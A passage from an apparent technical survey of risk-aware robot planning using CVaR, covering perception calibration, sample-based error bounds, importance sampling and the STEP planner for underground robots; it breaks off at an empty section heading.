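Objects that turn and have corners rarely allow such a simple formula. *DR2-MPPI* (Beklaryan, Barseghyan and colleagues, 2026) uses samples instead. Its planner takes a set of possible future positions and orientations for an obstacle, places the obstacle's shape at each one and measures its signed clearance from the robot's shape. Signed clearance is the gap between two shapes, and is negative when they overlap. The planner repeats this for every obstacle at every future step of every candidate path.

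A moving obstacle may have several distinct options. For example, a pedestrian at a kerb may wait or cross, and a single normal distribution would put the most likely position somewhere between the two. *DiffCVaR* (2026) keeps such options separate by using a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of normal distributions.

### Maps of obstacles and ground

An occupancy grid divides the surroundings into cells and stores the probability that each one is occupied. *A Novel Occupancy Mapping Framework for Risk-Aware Path Planning in Unstructured Environments* (Laconte, Kasmi and colleagues, 2020) shows that a collision probability computed by multiplying the probabilities that the cells on a path are free depends on the cell size. If every cell has an occupancy probability of 0.1, a path across two cells has a collision probability of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. If the cells are half as long and each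 probability is still 0.1, the same path crosses four cells and its collision probability is 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34. The calculation treats neighbouring cells as independent, although one object often fills several.

Their alternative, the Lambda Field, stores a collision rate λ per square metre:

λ = ln(1 + hits / misses) / e

Here hits is the number of laser beams that stopped in the cell, misses is the number that passed through it, and e is the area within which the lidar can locate a hit. If a robot sweeps an area A with constant λ, its collision probability is 1 − exp(−λA). Suppose each cell has 1 hit and 99 misses, and e is 0.05 m². Then λ is about 0.2, and a robot that sweeps 1 m² has an 18% chance of collision, whatever the cell size.

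Zuo, Prágr and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProTrav* that planners using height maps often calculate slope and step height from the average of the possible ground surfaces, which can hide a hazard. For example, suppose a robot estimates the height of two neighbouring points as zero, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 5 cm. The average surface has no step between the points, but the average step size across all the possible surfaces is 5.6 cm.

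The result also depends on how the errors are related. If an error always raised or lowered both points together, there would be no step. Zuo and colleagues therefore sample whole surfaces from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. They calculate slope, roughness and step height on each surface and combine these into a cost. In simulation, their robot reached its goal in more than 90% of runs on different terrains, compared with less than 40% for a baseline. The STEP system, covered in the section on path planning, also uses uncertain terrain maps and measures risk with CVaR.

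Zuo and colleagues summarise the costs at each location as the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations. This equals the VaR at a tail fraction of 0.05 if the costs are normally distributed, but they acknowledge that their costs generally are not. For driving over the dark patch, the formula gives 51, while the actual VaR is 10 and the CVaR is 86.

### Networks that disagree

An ensemble is a group of networks that learn the same task separately. *Continual Learning for Traversability Prediction with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation* (2026) uses one to predict how well a robot's movement will match its commands on a given terrain. Each network outputs a mean and a variance. The average of the variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread of the means estimates epistemic uncertainty. *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (2026) also gets multiple predictions from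 each network by switching off random units on each pass, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. Three networks with 20 passes each give 60 predictions of where a legged robot's feet will land.

Merging an ensemble's predictions into one normal distribution can make a state seem likely that no network predicted. Suppose three networks predict traction, the ratio of achieved to commanded speed, to be 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The merged distribution has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.29. It peaks at 0.6, which is very unlikely under all three networks' predictions, and puts an 8% probability on traction above 1.

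*EVORA* (Cai, Ancha and colleagues, 2023) divides traction into bins and predicts a probability for each, so the distribution can have two peaks. Its planner then averages the lowest part of the distribution and simulates the robot's motion with that one value. This takes much less computation than simulating every path under many traction values, but it doesn't give the CVaR of the cost.

For example, suppose traction is 0.8 with probability 0.9 and 0.2 with probability 0.1, and the robot must cover 10 m at a commanded speed of 1 m/s. At α = 0.2, the worst 20% of traction values average 0.5, which gives a travel time of 20 seconds. The CVaR of the travel time itself is 31 seconds, because time rises steeply as traction approaches zero. Cai and colleagues still found in their experiments that the shortcut of averaging traction first did at least as well as minimising the CVaR of the cost.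 They add a separate penalty for terrain unlike the training data, where the traction prediction is unreliable.

### Collision flag, clearance or damage

The simplest cost is 1 for any collision, whether a scrape or a violent crash, and 0 otherwise. Its average is the collision probability. When that probability is below α, CVaR is the probability divided by α, so it ranks actions as the average does, as in Thoma's lane example. For the bollard at α = 0.1, collisions make up 23% of the tail and harmless outcomes the rest.

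Graded costs depend on distance. Beklaryan and colleagues subtract the signed clearance from a required gap, so the cost keeps rising as the shapes overlap more deeply. In *Learning-based distributionally robust motion control with Gaussian processes* (2020), the cost is the robot's distance from the safe region, which is zero anywhere inside it. *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (2026) adds a squared term, which gives one deep violation a higher cost than two violations half as deep combined.

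These costs can rank the same two routes differently. Suppose the alternative to the bollard is a route along a wall with a gap of only 5 cm, which the robot knows to within a standard deviation of 1 cm. At α = 0.1, with a required gap of zero, the CVaRs are:

| Cost | Past the bollard | Along the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Collision flag | 0.23 | almost 0 |
| Depth of overlap | 2.1 cm | almost 0 |
| Negative of signed clearance | −6.1 cm | −3.2 cm |

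A robot that minimises CVaR takes the wall route under the first two costs, but under signed clearance it passes the bollard, where contact is far more likely. Most of the tail of the cost distribution for the bollard route consists of near misses, and their positive gaps cancel out the overlaps in the average.

Signed clearance works better as a limit than as something to minimise. *DiffCVaR* relies on the standard result that if the CVaR of the negative clearance is at most zero, the collision probability is at most α. The reverse doesn't hold. At α = 0.05, the bollard route has a collision probability of only 2.3%, but it fails this test because its CVaR is 1.6 cm. Beklaryan and colleagues' planner also uses a threshold, adding a penalty only when CVaR exceeds it.

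The direction of the scale often causes mistakes. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) applies CVaR directly to clearance. Small clearances are dangerous, so it averages the lower tail.

How deeply a robot overlaps an obstacle gives a rough idea of how severe a collision is. *Distributionally Robust CVaR-Based Safety Filtering for Motion Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2023) reports this overlap for simulated encounters in which the obstacle's position had heavier tails than the planner assumed. The worst collision with an ordinary CVaR limit had a clearance of −0.22, while the robot avoided collisions in every run with a limit that allowed for errors in the assumed distribution.

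Overlap on a map does not measure damage, which also depends on speed. Laconte and colleagues observe that crossing an area at 5 km/h is less risky than at 70 km/h, although the collision probability may be the same. They use the momentum a robot loses on impact, which for a fixed obstacle is 14 times higher at the faster speed. Kinetic energy would be 196 times higher, so the choice of measure affects how much fast crashes dominate the tail of the cost distribution.

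A cost that accounts for the obstacle's mass lets a robot drive through tall grass. If a robot of mass M moving at speed v hits an object of mass m and the two stay together, the robot loses momentum of Mmv / (M + m). A 50 kg robot at 1.5 m/s loses 75 kg·m/s against a concrete post but only about 1.5 kg·m/s against a 1 kg clump of grass.

Suppose a path through grass has a 2% chance of hiding a large rock. The robot is certain to touch something on this path, so the CVaR of a collision flag is 1, compared with 0.23 for the bollard. If the cost is lost momentum instead, the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 16 for the grass and 17 for a head-on collision with the bollard, which makes the grass slightly preferable. However, lost momentum assigns the same cost to hitting a person and hitting a sack of sand of the same mass.

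A designer can also remove the tail of the cost distribution by accident. Zuo and colleagues pass their terrain score through a curve that cannot exceed 2, so that extreme values don't dominate. Terrain at three times the robot's limit gets a cost of 1.93, and terrain at ten times the limit gets almost exactly 2. The planner then can't treat a deep pit as much worse than a high kerb, whatever tail fraction the designer chooses.

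### Measuring and repairing calibration

All of these calculations need probabilities that match observed frequencies. The usual test is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by confidence, finds the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps weighted by group size. Suppose half of a network's predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and 80% of those are correct, while the other half have a confidence of 0.6 and 60% of those are correct. The ECE is then 0.05.

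*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) measured the equivalent error for a camera-based and a lidar-based detector of road users and obstacles. It also tested both on artificially corrupted sensor data and compared several repairs that adjust a network's outputs after training. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a fixed number T before turning them into probabilities. Isotonic regression fits a step-shaped curve that maps predicted confidence to observed frequency. The density-aware version also uses how closely an object's internal features match those of the training data. The results below, in per cent, are for repairs fitted separately to each class on uncorrupted data.

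| | Camera | Camera, corrupted | Lidar | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.3 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 13.4 |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Density-aware isotonic | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

The repairs helped a lot in familiar conditions, but when the data were corrupted, errors more than doubled with both forms of isotonic regression and rose by more than 70% with temperature scaling. Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout did slightly worse than no repair, with errors of 9.1% and 9.5% for the camera. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute this to the merging step, which often combined neighbouring objects such as traffic cones.

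A repair like this can change the robot's decision about the dark patch. Suppose tests show that the camera network needs T = 2. Its probabilities for shadow, debris and drop then change from 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10 to 0.50, 0.31 and 0.19. Combining these with the same depth reading as before raises the probability of a drop from 0.02 to 0.047. The CVaR of driving on at α = 0.1 rises from 47 to 100, and the expected cost rises from 4.7 to 10.5, so a robot that minimises expected cost now takes the detour.

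Current networks that predict which parts of a three-dimensional scene are occupied, and by what, are also poorly calibrated. In *VoxSAOR*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found ECEs of 0.16, 0.22 and 0.23 for three camera-based models on a driving dataset. They averaged the errors for empty and occupied space so that the large amount of empty space wouldn't dominate. Their training method reduced the 0.22 to 0.20 but barely changed the other two.

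Miscalibrated networks can also be underconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that newer image classifiers tend to be underconfident on familiar images. An underconfident network spreads too much probability over unlikely classes, and if some of those are dangerous, the planner will be too cautious. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of one such classifier, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016. On heavily corrupted images, however, it raised another new classifier's ECE, by 0.034 at the highest severity.

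Some robots rely on the confidence that a vision-language model states in its answer. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found that most of the general instruction-following and text-reasoning models it tested were overconfident, with expected calibration errors above 0.25 in most settings. Models trained for visual reasoning were better calibrated. The tested models, which included GPT-4.1, are now several generations old.

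A position estimate is well calibrated if its intervals contain the true position as often as their stated level, so that 90% intervals contain it 90% of the time. The miscalibration area is the average absolute difference between stated and actual coverage over all levels from 0 to 100%. Beemelmanns and colleagues measured a miscalibration area of 4.4% for object positions from the camera-based detector and 4.7% for those from the lidar-based one. Temperature scaling reduced these to 1.7% and 1.5%. If the standard deviation of the gap to the bollard were 0.5 m instead of the stated 0.25 m, the collision probability would be 16% instead of 2.3%.

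None of these scores focuses on the part of the distribution that most affects CVaR. A detector whose intervals were perfectly calibrated up to 95% coverage, but whose largest 5% of errors were far bigger than predicted, could have a miscalibration area of only 0.125%. The detection scores have a similar gap because Beemelmanns and colleagues discarded detections with a confidence below 0.05, so a possible drop with a probability of 0.02 would not enter the score. Detection calibration also doesn't count objects that the detector missed entirely.

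*Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* notes that such repairs have no statistical guarantee. Conformal prediction, described in a later section, guarantees coverage under stated assumptions.

Another option is to leave the probabilities unchanged and add a safety margin. Beklaryan and colleagues consider every distribution of obstacle positions within a chosen Wasserstein distance ε of the predicted one. In its simplest form, the Wasserstein distance is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They prove that the worst CVaR among these distributions is at most the predicted CVaR plus ε/α, where α is the tail fraction (in their notation, α is the confidence level). At α = 0.1, allowing for an average shift of 2 cm therefore adds 20 cm to the required clearance.

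Unlike CVaR alone, this can account for an obstacle being at a position that had zero probability, but it still can't account for an obstacle that perception missed. In 100 simulated runs per scenario, the planner had no collisions when controlling a ground vehicle and one when controlling a small drone. Because ε was chosen by trial, these results don't come with a guaranteed probability of safety.

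### Misreading a traffic sign

Liu, Kamale and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving*, applied the whole calculation to a car approaching a traffic sign. A neural network outputs a probability for each of ten possible signs. From far away the image is small and noisy, so these probabilities fluctuate from frame to frame. Liu and colleagues pick the label that would be least costly to get wrong, instead of the most probable label, which is the usual choice.

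They divide the approach into six time intervals and fit a Dirichlet distribution to the network's outputs in each one. A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to one, so it can describe how the network's outputs vary with the noise.

They then divide the space of all possible beliefs into ten regions, one for each sign. The "stop" region, for example, contains every belief in which "stop" has the highest probability. The share of the Dirichlet distribution that falls in a region is the chance that a noisy image will lead to that label. They compute each share by numerical integration.

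The costs, in thousands of euros, come from a table that Liu and colleagues based on estimates of fines and vehicle damage. Each entry is the cost of acting on one sign when the true sign is another, or zero if the label is correct. For each label the car might act on, the table and the ten shares define a cost variable, whose CVaR is calculated as it was for the dark patch.

A smaller invented example has three signs, with shares of 0.05 for stop, 0.90 for a speed limit and 0.05 for construction. Costs are in thousands of euros, and α is 0.1.

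| Car acts on | If stop | If speed limit | If construction | Average | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 30 | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Speed limit | 60 | 0 | 10 | 3.5 | 35 |
| Construction | 15 | 2 | 0 | 2.55 | 8.5 |

The most likely label is the speed limit, but the car acts on the construction sign, so it slows down and takes care. Liu and colleagues saw the same behaviour in their tests, where their method commonly chose "construction" when images were poor.

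The car can delay its decision. The method keeps a weighted average of the CVaRs from all the intervals so far, with more weight on recent ones. The car acts only when the lowest average is below a limit, which Liu and colleagues set at €10,000 with α = 0.1. A higher limit let the car decide earlier. For one sign that was expensive to misread, the car waited until the last interval.

The method was tested on images from a German traffic sign dataset, with noise and blur added. It chose the correct driving action nearly 20% more often than picking the most likely label did, across different levels of noise and resolution. This comparison used single intervals, without the running average.

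The gain may come more from the cost table than from CVaR. In the invented example, minimising the average cost also leads to "construction", and Liu and colleagues did not test that rule. Some signs call for the same action, so a method that accounts for this has an advantage over one that uses only labels. The tests measured correct actions on still images, and no car drove in response.

A more serious weakness of using the Dirichlet distribution is that it measures how often noise changes the winning label rather than the probability that the label is wrong. Suppose the network outputs 0.55 for a speed limit and 0.45 for a stop sign in every frame. Almost all of the distribution then falls in the speed limit region, so the computed CVaR of acting on the speed limit is close to zero. It would be 60 if the planner used the network's probabilities directly. A network that makes the same confident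 mistake in every frame (discussed in a later section) would also appear to carry almost no risk.

Liu and colleagues did not design a controller that uses these risks, leaving that for future work. EVORA, from later in 2023, also combines Dirichlet distributions with CVaR, and Cai and colleagues tested it on wheeled and four-legged robots. But its Dirichlet distribution describes terrain traction and comes directly from a network instead of being fitted to a series of frames.

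*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) addresses plans that depend on many uncertain labels at once. Calculating a plan's exact chance of success takes work proportional to n × 2^(nm) for n states and m yes-or-no labels. With 2 labels, this is about 10 million for 10 states and about 22 trillion for 20 states, so its method approximates the answer.

*One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) gives a reason to choose a cautious action when perception is incomplete. In one of its examples, a truck ahead may brake because a hidden vehicle is changing lanes. The expected loss is 0.02 for a driver who reacts only to the truck and 0 for one who takes a fixed cautious action.

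## Estimating the worst outcomes from few samples

To calculate CVaR, a planner usually needs either a formula for the whole cost distribution or samples from it, because most cost variables have too many possible values to list them all and add up the worst.

### Formulas and samples

If the cost follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, averaging over the tail gives an exact formula:

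CVaR(Z) = μ + σ × φ(z) / α

Here z is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which the tail begins, and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at that point. At α = 0.1, z is 1.282 and φ(z) is 0.1755, so CVaR is the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations. At α = 0.05, the multiplier is 2.063. The earlier figure of −6.1 cm for the signed clearance past the bollard is −50 + 1.755 × 25.

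The formula can be badly wrong when a rare outcome has a far higher cost than the rest. Driving over the dark patch has a mean cost of 4.7 and a standard deviation of 28. At α = 0.1, the formula gives a CVaR of 54, not far from the true value of 47. At α = 0.02, it gives 73, but the true value is 200.

Sampling works for any distribution. The planner draws n samples of the cost, sorts them and averages the worst αn. If αn isn't a whole number, it counts only part of the last one. With 25 samples and α = 0.1, for example, it adds the two highest costs and half of the third, then divides by 2.5.

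Particles in a belief usually have unequal weights, so the planner works down from the most expensive particle until the weights add up to α. Pariente and Indelman write this as a weighted version of Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, where the weights wᵢ sum to one:

CVaR ≈ min over c of { c + Σ wᵢ × max(Zᵢ − c, 0) / α }

Suppose the delivery robot represents its belief from the camera image with 200 particles: 130 for a shadow, 50 for debris and 20 for a drop. After the robot updates its belief with the depth reading, each shadow particle has a weight of 0.007, each debris particle 0.0014 and each drop particle 0.001. The worst tenth of the weight consists of all the drop and debris particles and about one and a half shadow particles, and the CVaR is again 47.

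### What 200 samples can miss

With 200 equally weighted samples, the estimate depends on only 20 of them at α = 0.1 and two at α = 0.01.

If the robot draws 200 samples directly from its updated belief about the dark patch, it gets four drops on average. Each drop adds 10 to the estimated CVaR, which has a standard error of about 20. Two more drops than average would raise the estimate from 47 to about 67, and two fewer would lower it to about 27.

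An error of that size doesn't always matter. The detour costs 5, and the estimated CVaR of driving on falls below 5 in less than 0.2% of cases, so the robot almost always takes the detour. A robot that minimises expected cost would choose less reliably from the same samples, because driving on has a true average cost of 4.7, close to the detour's 5. It would drive on about 60% of the time. The number of samples a planner needs therefore depends on how close the options are on the measure it minimises.

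Rarer hazards make CVaR harder to estimate. A hazard with a probability of 0.001 is absent from 200 samples 82% of the time, since 0.999²⁰⁰ = 0.82. If the hazard has a cost of 200 and every other outcome has a cost of 0, the true CVaR at α = 0.1 is 2. The estimate is 0 in 82% of cases and at least 10 in the rest, so it is never close to the true value. About 3,000 samples are needed for a 95% chance of including the hazard at least once.

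Sample estimates of CVaR also tend to be slightly too low, because the planner uses the same samples to choose c and to evaluate the formula. With ten samples of a normally distributed cost and α = 0.1, the estimate is the highest sample, which is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, while the true CVaR is 1.755 above it. With 200 samples, the estimate is on average only about 0.01 standard deviations too low.

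Comparing many actions makes this optimism worse, since the action with the lowest estimate may just have had lucky samples. If 50 equally risky actions have independent, normally distributed errors, the lowest estimate is on average 2.25 standard errors too low. Testing every action against the same sampled futures, as Han and Zhu's planner does, makes the comparison depend less on lucky samples.

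### A guaranteed limit on the error

The cumulative distribution of a cost gives, for each value z, the probability that the cost is at most z. If the estimated cumulative distribution is off by at most e at every value, the error in CVaR has a simple limit:

error in CVaR ≤ (cost range / α) × e

The proof uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, in which the expectation E[max(Z − c, 0)] equals the area under the curve P(Z > z) between c and the highest possible cost. If that curve is off by at most e everywhere, the area is off by at most e times the cost range, and dividing by α gives the limit above. This limit holds for every c, so it also holds for the minimum over c. Pariente and Indelman prove the same result using the Wasserstein distance.

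The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result in statistics, supplies e. With n independent samples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

e = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

For 200 samples and 95% confidence, e is 0.096. With a cost range of 200 and α = 0.1, the limit on the error is 2,000 × 0.096 = 192, which is nearly the whole range. Reducing the limit to 10 requires e = 0.005, which takes about 74,000 samples. The required number of samples grows with the square of 1/α, so at α = 0.01 it is about 7.4 million.

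The number of samples needed grows slowly with the number of actions compared. Replacing δ with δ/K makes the limit hold for K actions at once, and with 50 actions this roughly doubles the number of samples. Han and Zhu prove a limit of this kind for all the velocities their planner considers, but they point out that it holds only relative to the planner's model of how obstacles move. If that model is wrong, more samples make the estimate more precise but do not correct the error.

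The limit is very conservative because it allows for the largest possible error at every cost level, all in the harmful direction. For the dark patch, about 3,000 samples, roughly a twenty-fifth of the number the limit requires, are enough for the estimate to be within 10 of the true CVaR 95% of the time.

The theory requires even more samples when the particles are weighted. The number depends on the largest factor by which reweighting raises any state's probability. In the depth-sensor example, this factor is 1.4, because the probability of a shadow rises from 0.65 to 0.91. Under Pariente and Indelman's theorem, getting e below 0.1 with 95% confidence would take about 12,000 particles, compared with 185 unweighted samples.

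Pariente and Indelman used 200 particles at α = 0.1 in their experiments and describe the theoretical requirement as conservative. They also tried 50, 100 and 500 particles in two simulated environments, and their CVaR planner had a lower computed risk than an ordinary one every time. In one environment, the computed risk rose at 500 particles for both planners, probably because handling more particles left less of the four-second time limit for looking ahead. However, each planner's computed risk came from its own particles, so it would leave out any hazard missing from them.

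### Getting more from the same samples

Better mathematics can narrow the guaranteed range without extra samples. In *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019) derived upper and lower limits that use the sampled costs as well as the cost range. They proved that their lower limit is always tighter than the previous best (Brown, 2007) and found that their upper limit is tighter in most cases.

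Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, rewrote these limits in a form that is easier to interpret. For the upper limit, one assumes that the samples have missed a probability of e and assigns the highest possible cost to it. The worst samples fill the remaining α − e of the tail:

upper limit = (e/α) × highest possible cost + (1 − e/α) × CVaR of the samples at α − e

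The lower limit comes from assuming the opposite, that the worst fraction e of the samples was bad luck, and replacing it with the next-worst samples. Each limit covers error in only one direction, so e is slightly smaller here, equal to √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The table applies both limits to driving over the dark patch at α = 0.1, assuming the samples match the belief exactly. Each limit has 95% confidence. The last column shows the range around the true value in which 95% of estimates typically fall.

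| Samples | Lower limit | Upper limit | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.3 | 200 | ±39 |
| 2,000 | 6.3 | 100 | ±12 |
| 20,000 | 30 | 64 | ±4 |

With 2,000 samples, the lower limit on the CVaR of driving on is above the detour's cost of 5. The robot can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the detour has the lower CVaR, although the exact CVaR of driving on is still very uncertain. The simpler limit based on the cost range would need more samples to show this, because at 2,000 samples it allows a CVaR of zero.

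The upper limit depends on the highest possible cost, which the designer has to supply. If the designer sets this maximum too low, the guarantee does not hold. Thomas and Learned-Miller's paper originally said that the upper limit did not depend on the maximum, but Thomas (2020) corrected this in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* to say that the limit is independent only of the lowest possible cost. If a robot's fall could have a cost of 2,000, the upper limit at 2,000 samples rises from 100 to 593, even if no sample has a cost above 200.

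For very small tail fractions, Brown's older upper limit can be better because its width grows with 1/√α, while Thomas and Learned-Miller's grows with 1/α. For a continuous cost with a range of 200 and α = 0.01, Brown's formula needs about 820,000 samples to keep the true CVaR from exceeding the estimate by more than 10. The simpler limit needs about 6 million for the same guarantee.

*PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) replaces most of the dependence on the cost range with a dependence on CVaR itself, which helps when even the tail costs are low compared with the worst case. Its formula needs about 12,500 samples to give the dark patch a margin of 10 at α = 0.1, while the simpler one-sided limit needs about 60,000. But a planner can't use the formula directly, because it contains the unknown CVaR.

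Some costs have no natural maximum. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) covers such costs if very high values become rare quickly enough, as in a normal distribution. But its bounds contain constants that depend on the shape of the true distribution, which is rarely known in robotics.

### Using a cheaper distribution

Drawing each sample can also be slow, especially if the planner must simulate a complicated sensor. Pariente and Indelman showed that the planner can sample from a simpler distribution instead, if the maximum difference between the two cumulative distributions is known. The formulas for the limits stay the same, but e includes this difference as well as the sampling error.

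Suppose a simplified model happens to give the usual probabilities for the dark patch, but its cumulative distribution may be off by up to 0.02. Even unlimited samples would then only place the CVaR of driving on between 7 and 86, which is still enough to choose the detour. Once the error e reaches α, however, the whole tail could consist of outcomes with the highest possible cost, so the upper limit is just that cost.

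In the test, the distribution that was slower to sample was a mixture of five normal distributions and the faster one was a single normal distribution, both restricted to values between −1 and 1. Sampling from the single normal distribution was about 3.6 times faster. Computing both limits from it took less than a third of the time needed to estimate CVaR from the mixture.

Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, extended the method to the total cost of a series of actions. They replaced a detailed model of the robot's sensor with a single normal distribution. Before the robot starts, their method compares the two sensor models at 100 sampled states and stores the differences. During planning, it reweights these differences for the states the robot expects to visit and adds them up over the steps. If the lower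 limit for one plan is above the upper limit for another, the planner can discard the first plan without running the detailed model.

The experiments compared one safe and one dangerous sequence of actions in each of three simulated tasks, with α = 0.5. The limits separated the two sequences every time. The calculation was about 21 times faster than with the detailed model in a navigation task, 9 times faster in a pursuit task and 8 times faster in an object-pushing task. For a neural network policy in the navigation task, at α = 0.1, it was about 5 times faster.

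These speedups come with weak guarantees. In the pursuit task, the estimated difference between the models was 0.52 for the dangerous sequence, which is more than α. The upper limit then becomes the highest total cost among the samples, and the lower limit also changes form. Pariente and Indelman's theorem still covers this case, but the guaranteed probability falls by about as much as the models differ. With δ = 0.05, the guaranteed probability that each limit holds is below 46%.

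At α = 0.1, the differences for the full sequences exceeded α in all three tasks. The limits still separated safe from dangerous sequences, but the highest sampled cost is a poor guide to rare hazards because they may not appear in the samples. The method saves time only if simulating the robot's motion takes less computation than simulating its sensor. The limits also widen as differences build up over a long plan.

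### Sampling the hazards more often

Importance sampling draws dangerous outcomes more often than they really occur and reduces their weights to compensate. For the hazard with a probability of 0.001 and a cost of 200, a planner that draws it in half of the samples multiplies the weight of each appearance by 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. With 200 samples, the estimated CVaR is 2 with a standard error of 0.14. Ordinary sampling has a standard error of 4.5 with the same number of samples and would need about 200,000 to reach 0.14.

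The particles in the depth-sensor example had a similar advantage by chance. The probability of a drop was 0.10 after the camera reading, so 20 particles represented drops when the depth reading reduced that probability to 0.02. A CVaR estimate from such a set has a standard error of about 10, half that of an estimate from 200 samples drawn from the updated belief.

Thrun, Langford and Verma, in *Risk Sensitive Particle Filters*, built this effect into the belief itself. A standard particle filter concentrates on likely states and may lose track of an unlikely but dangerous one. Their filter distributes particles according to both how likely each state is and how bad it would be to lose track of it. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty*, applied importance sampling to the futures that a planner simulates, and found that it improved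 performance when critical events were rare.

The dual form of CVaR suggests sampling more often the outcomes whose probabilities the adversary raises. If the planner draws 200 samples for the dark patch from the adversary's distribution at α = 0.1, their plain average is 47 with a standard error of 5.4, compared with a standard error of about 20 when it samples from the original distribution. *Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) uses this idea in a method for minimising CVaR.

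Sampling from the tail is difficult because it requires knowing where the tail is, which changes with each action the planner evaluates. Methods such as the one in *An adaptive importance sampling algorithm for risk-averse optimization* (2025) therefore adjust the sampling as the search proceeds. A poor adjustment can make the estimate worse than ordinary sampling would, because a hazard that the planner samples too rarely gets a very large weight when it does appear.

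## Planning a path under a limit on risk

A path planner can use CVaR as a cost or as a limit. As a cost, CVaR is added to other costs such as path length, and the planner picks the path with the lowest total. With a limit, the planner rules out every path whose CVaR exceeds the limit and picks the best of the rest. A limit is easier to state as a safety requirement, but sometimes no path meets it.

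STEP (Stochastic Traversability Evaluation and Planning) uses CVaR in both ways. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Caltech developed it for ground robots in caves, mines and rubble. Fan, Otsu and colleagues (2021) described the original version in *STEP*. Dixit, Fan and colleagues (2023) extended it in a paper of the same name, after using it in DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition. Akella and colleagues call STEP the first framework to put CVaR-based planning and control on a fully autonomous robot.

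### How STEP scores the ground

STEP merges scans from all the robot's sensors, taken over a short time window, into one point cloud. It records the age of each point because the robot's position estimate drifts, which makes older points less reliable. It then separates ground from obstacles and divides the ground into grid cells. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements, estimates each cell's height and the likely error, which is large for cells with few measurements.

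From this map, STEP scores each cell for several hazards, including collision, steps in the ground, slopes that could tip the robot over, slipping and sudden drops. Some of these are hard to judge from a distance. The wheeled robot had 10 cm of ground clearance, and detecting a 10 cm step from 100 m away would require an orientation estimate accurate to within 0.06 degrees. STEP therefore adjusts its detection thresholds with distance.

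Drops are difficult to detect because the lidar gets no reflection from a hole. It also gets none from ground it hasn't scanned yet, which caused false alarms when the robot turned into a new room. Dixit and colleagues solved this by marking a gap as a drop only after the robot has seen it clearly from enough different positions, but the robot then takes longer to recognise a real drop. Mud and water reflect lidar weakly, so STEP treats a gap surrounded by weak reflections as deep water.

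Each hazard score has a mean and a variance. STEP assumes that the scores are independent and normally distributed, and takes their weighted average, which is also normal. The CVaR of the cell is the mean of this average plus a multiple of its standard deviation, as in the previous section.

The independence assumption can make a cell look safer than it is. Suppose the step and slope scores both have a mean of 0.2, a standard deviation of 0.2 and a weight of one half. If they are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 0.14, and its CVaR at a tail fraction of 0.1 is 0.45. If a single error in the height map raises or lowers both scores together, the standard deviation is 0.2 and the CVaR is 0.55. STEP's published maps show cells above 0.5 as risky, so under the independence assumption this cell would not be shown as risky when it should be.

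Averaging can also hide one severe hazard among several mild ones. STEP partly avoids this by marking cells with obstacles or very high steps as impassable, whatever their average score.

### From the risk map to a movement

STEP plans in two stages because the full problem takes too long to solve over a long distance. It first runs A*, a standard search method, on the grid to find the path that minimizes the sum of the CVaR at each step plus a penalty for length. Summing CVaR this way amounts to a nested risk measure, which the next section explains. The search considers only position, so for each position it uses an upper bound on the risk across all speeds and orientations.

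Model predictive control (MPC) then turns the path into a movement. It optimises a short stretch of movement, carries out the beginning and plans again. STEP starts from a library of candidate movements that includes the previous plan, braking, various turns and random variations. It picks the best-scoring candidate and improves it by solving a series of simpler problems.

At this stage, CVaR is both part of the cost function and a limit. STEP treats any area whose CVaR exceeds a maximum as an obstacle and requires the robot's outline to stay clear of it. It also limits tilt, acceleration and speed. If the optimisation finds no good solution, the robot follows the lowest-cost collision-free trajectory among the candidates. If every candidate leads to a collision, it brakes as hard as it can.

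The speed limit appears to be misprinted in both papers. Dixit and colleagues explain that the limit reduces the robot's kinetic energy in riskier places, so that accidents do less damage. But the printed inequality keeps speed below a constant multiplied by the risk, which would let the robot go faster where the risk is higher and stop it from moving where the risk is zero. To match the explanation, the maximum speed has to fall as risk rises.

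### Tests in simulation and underground

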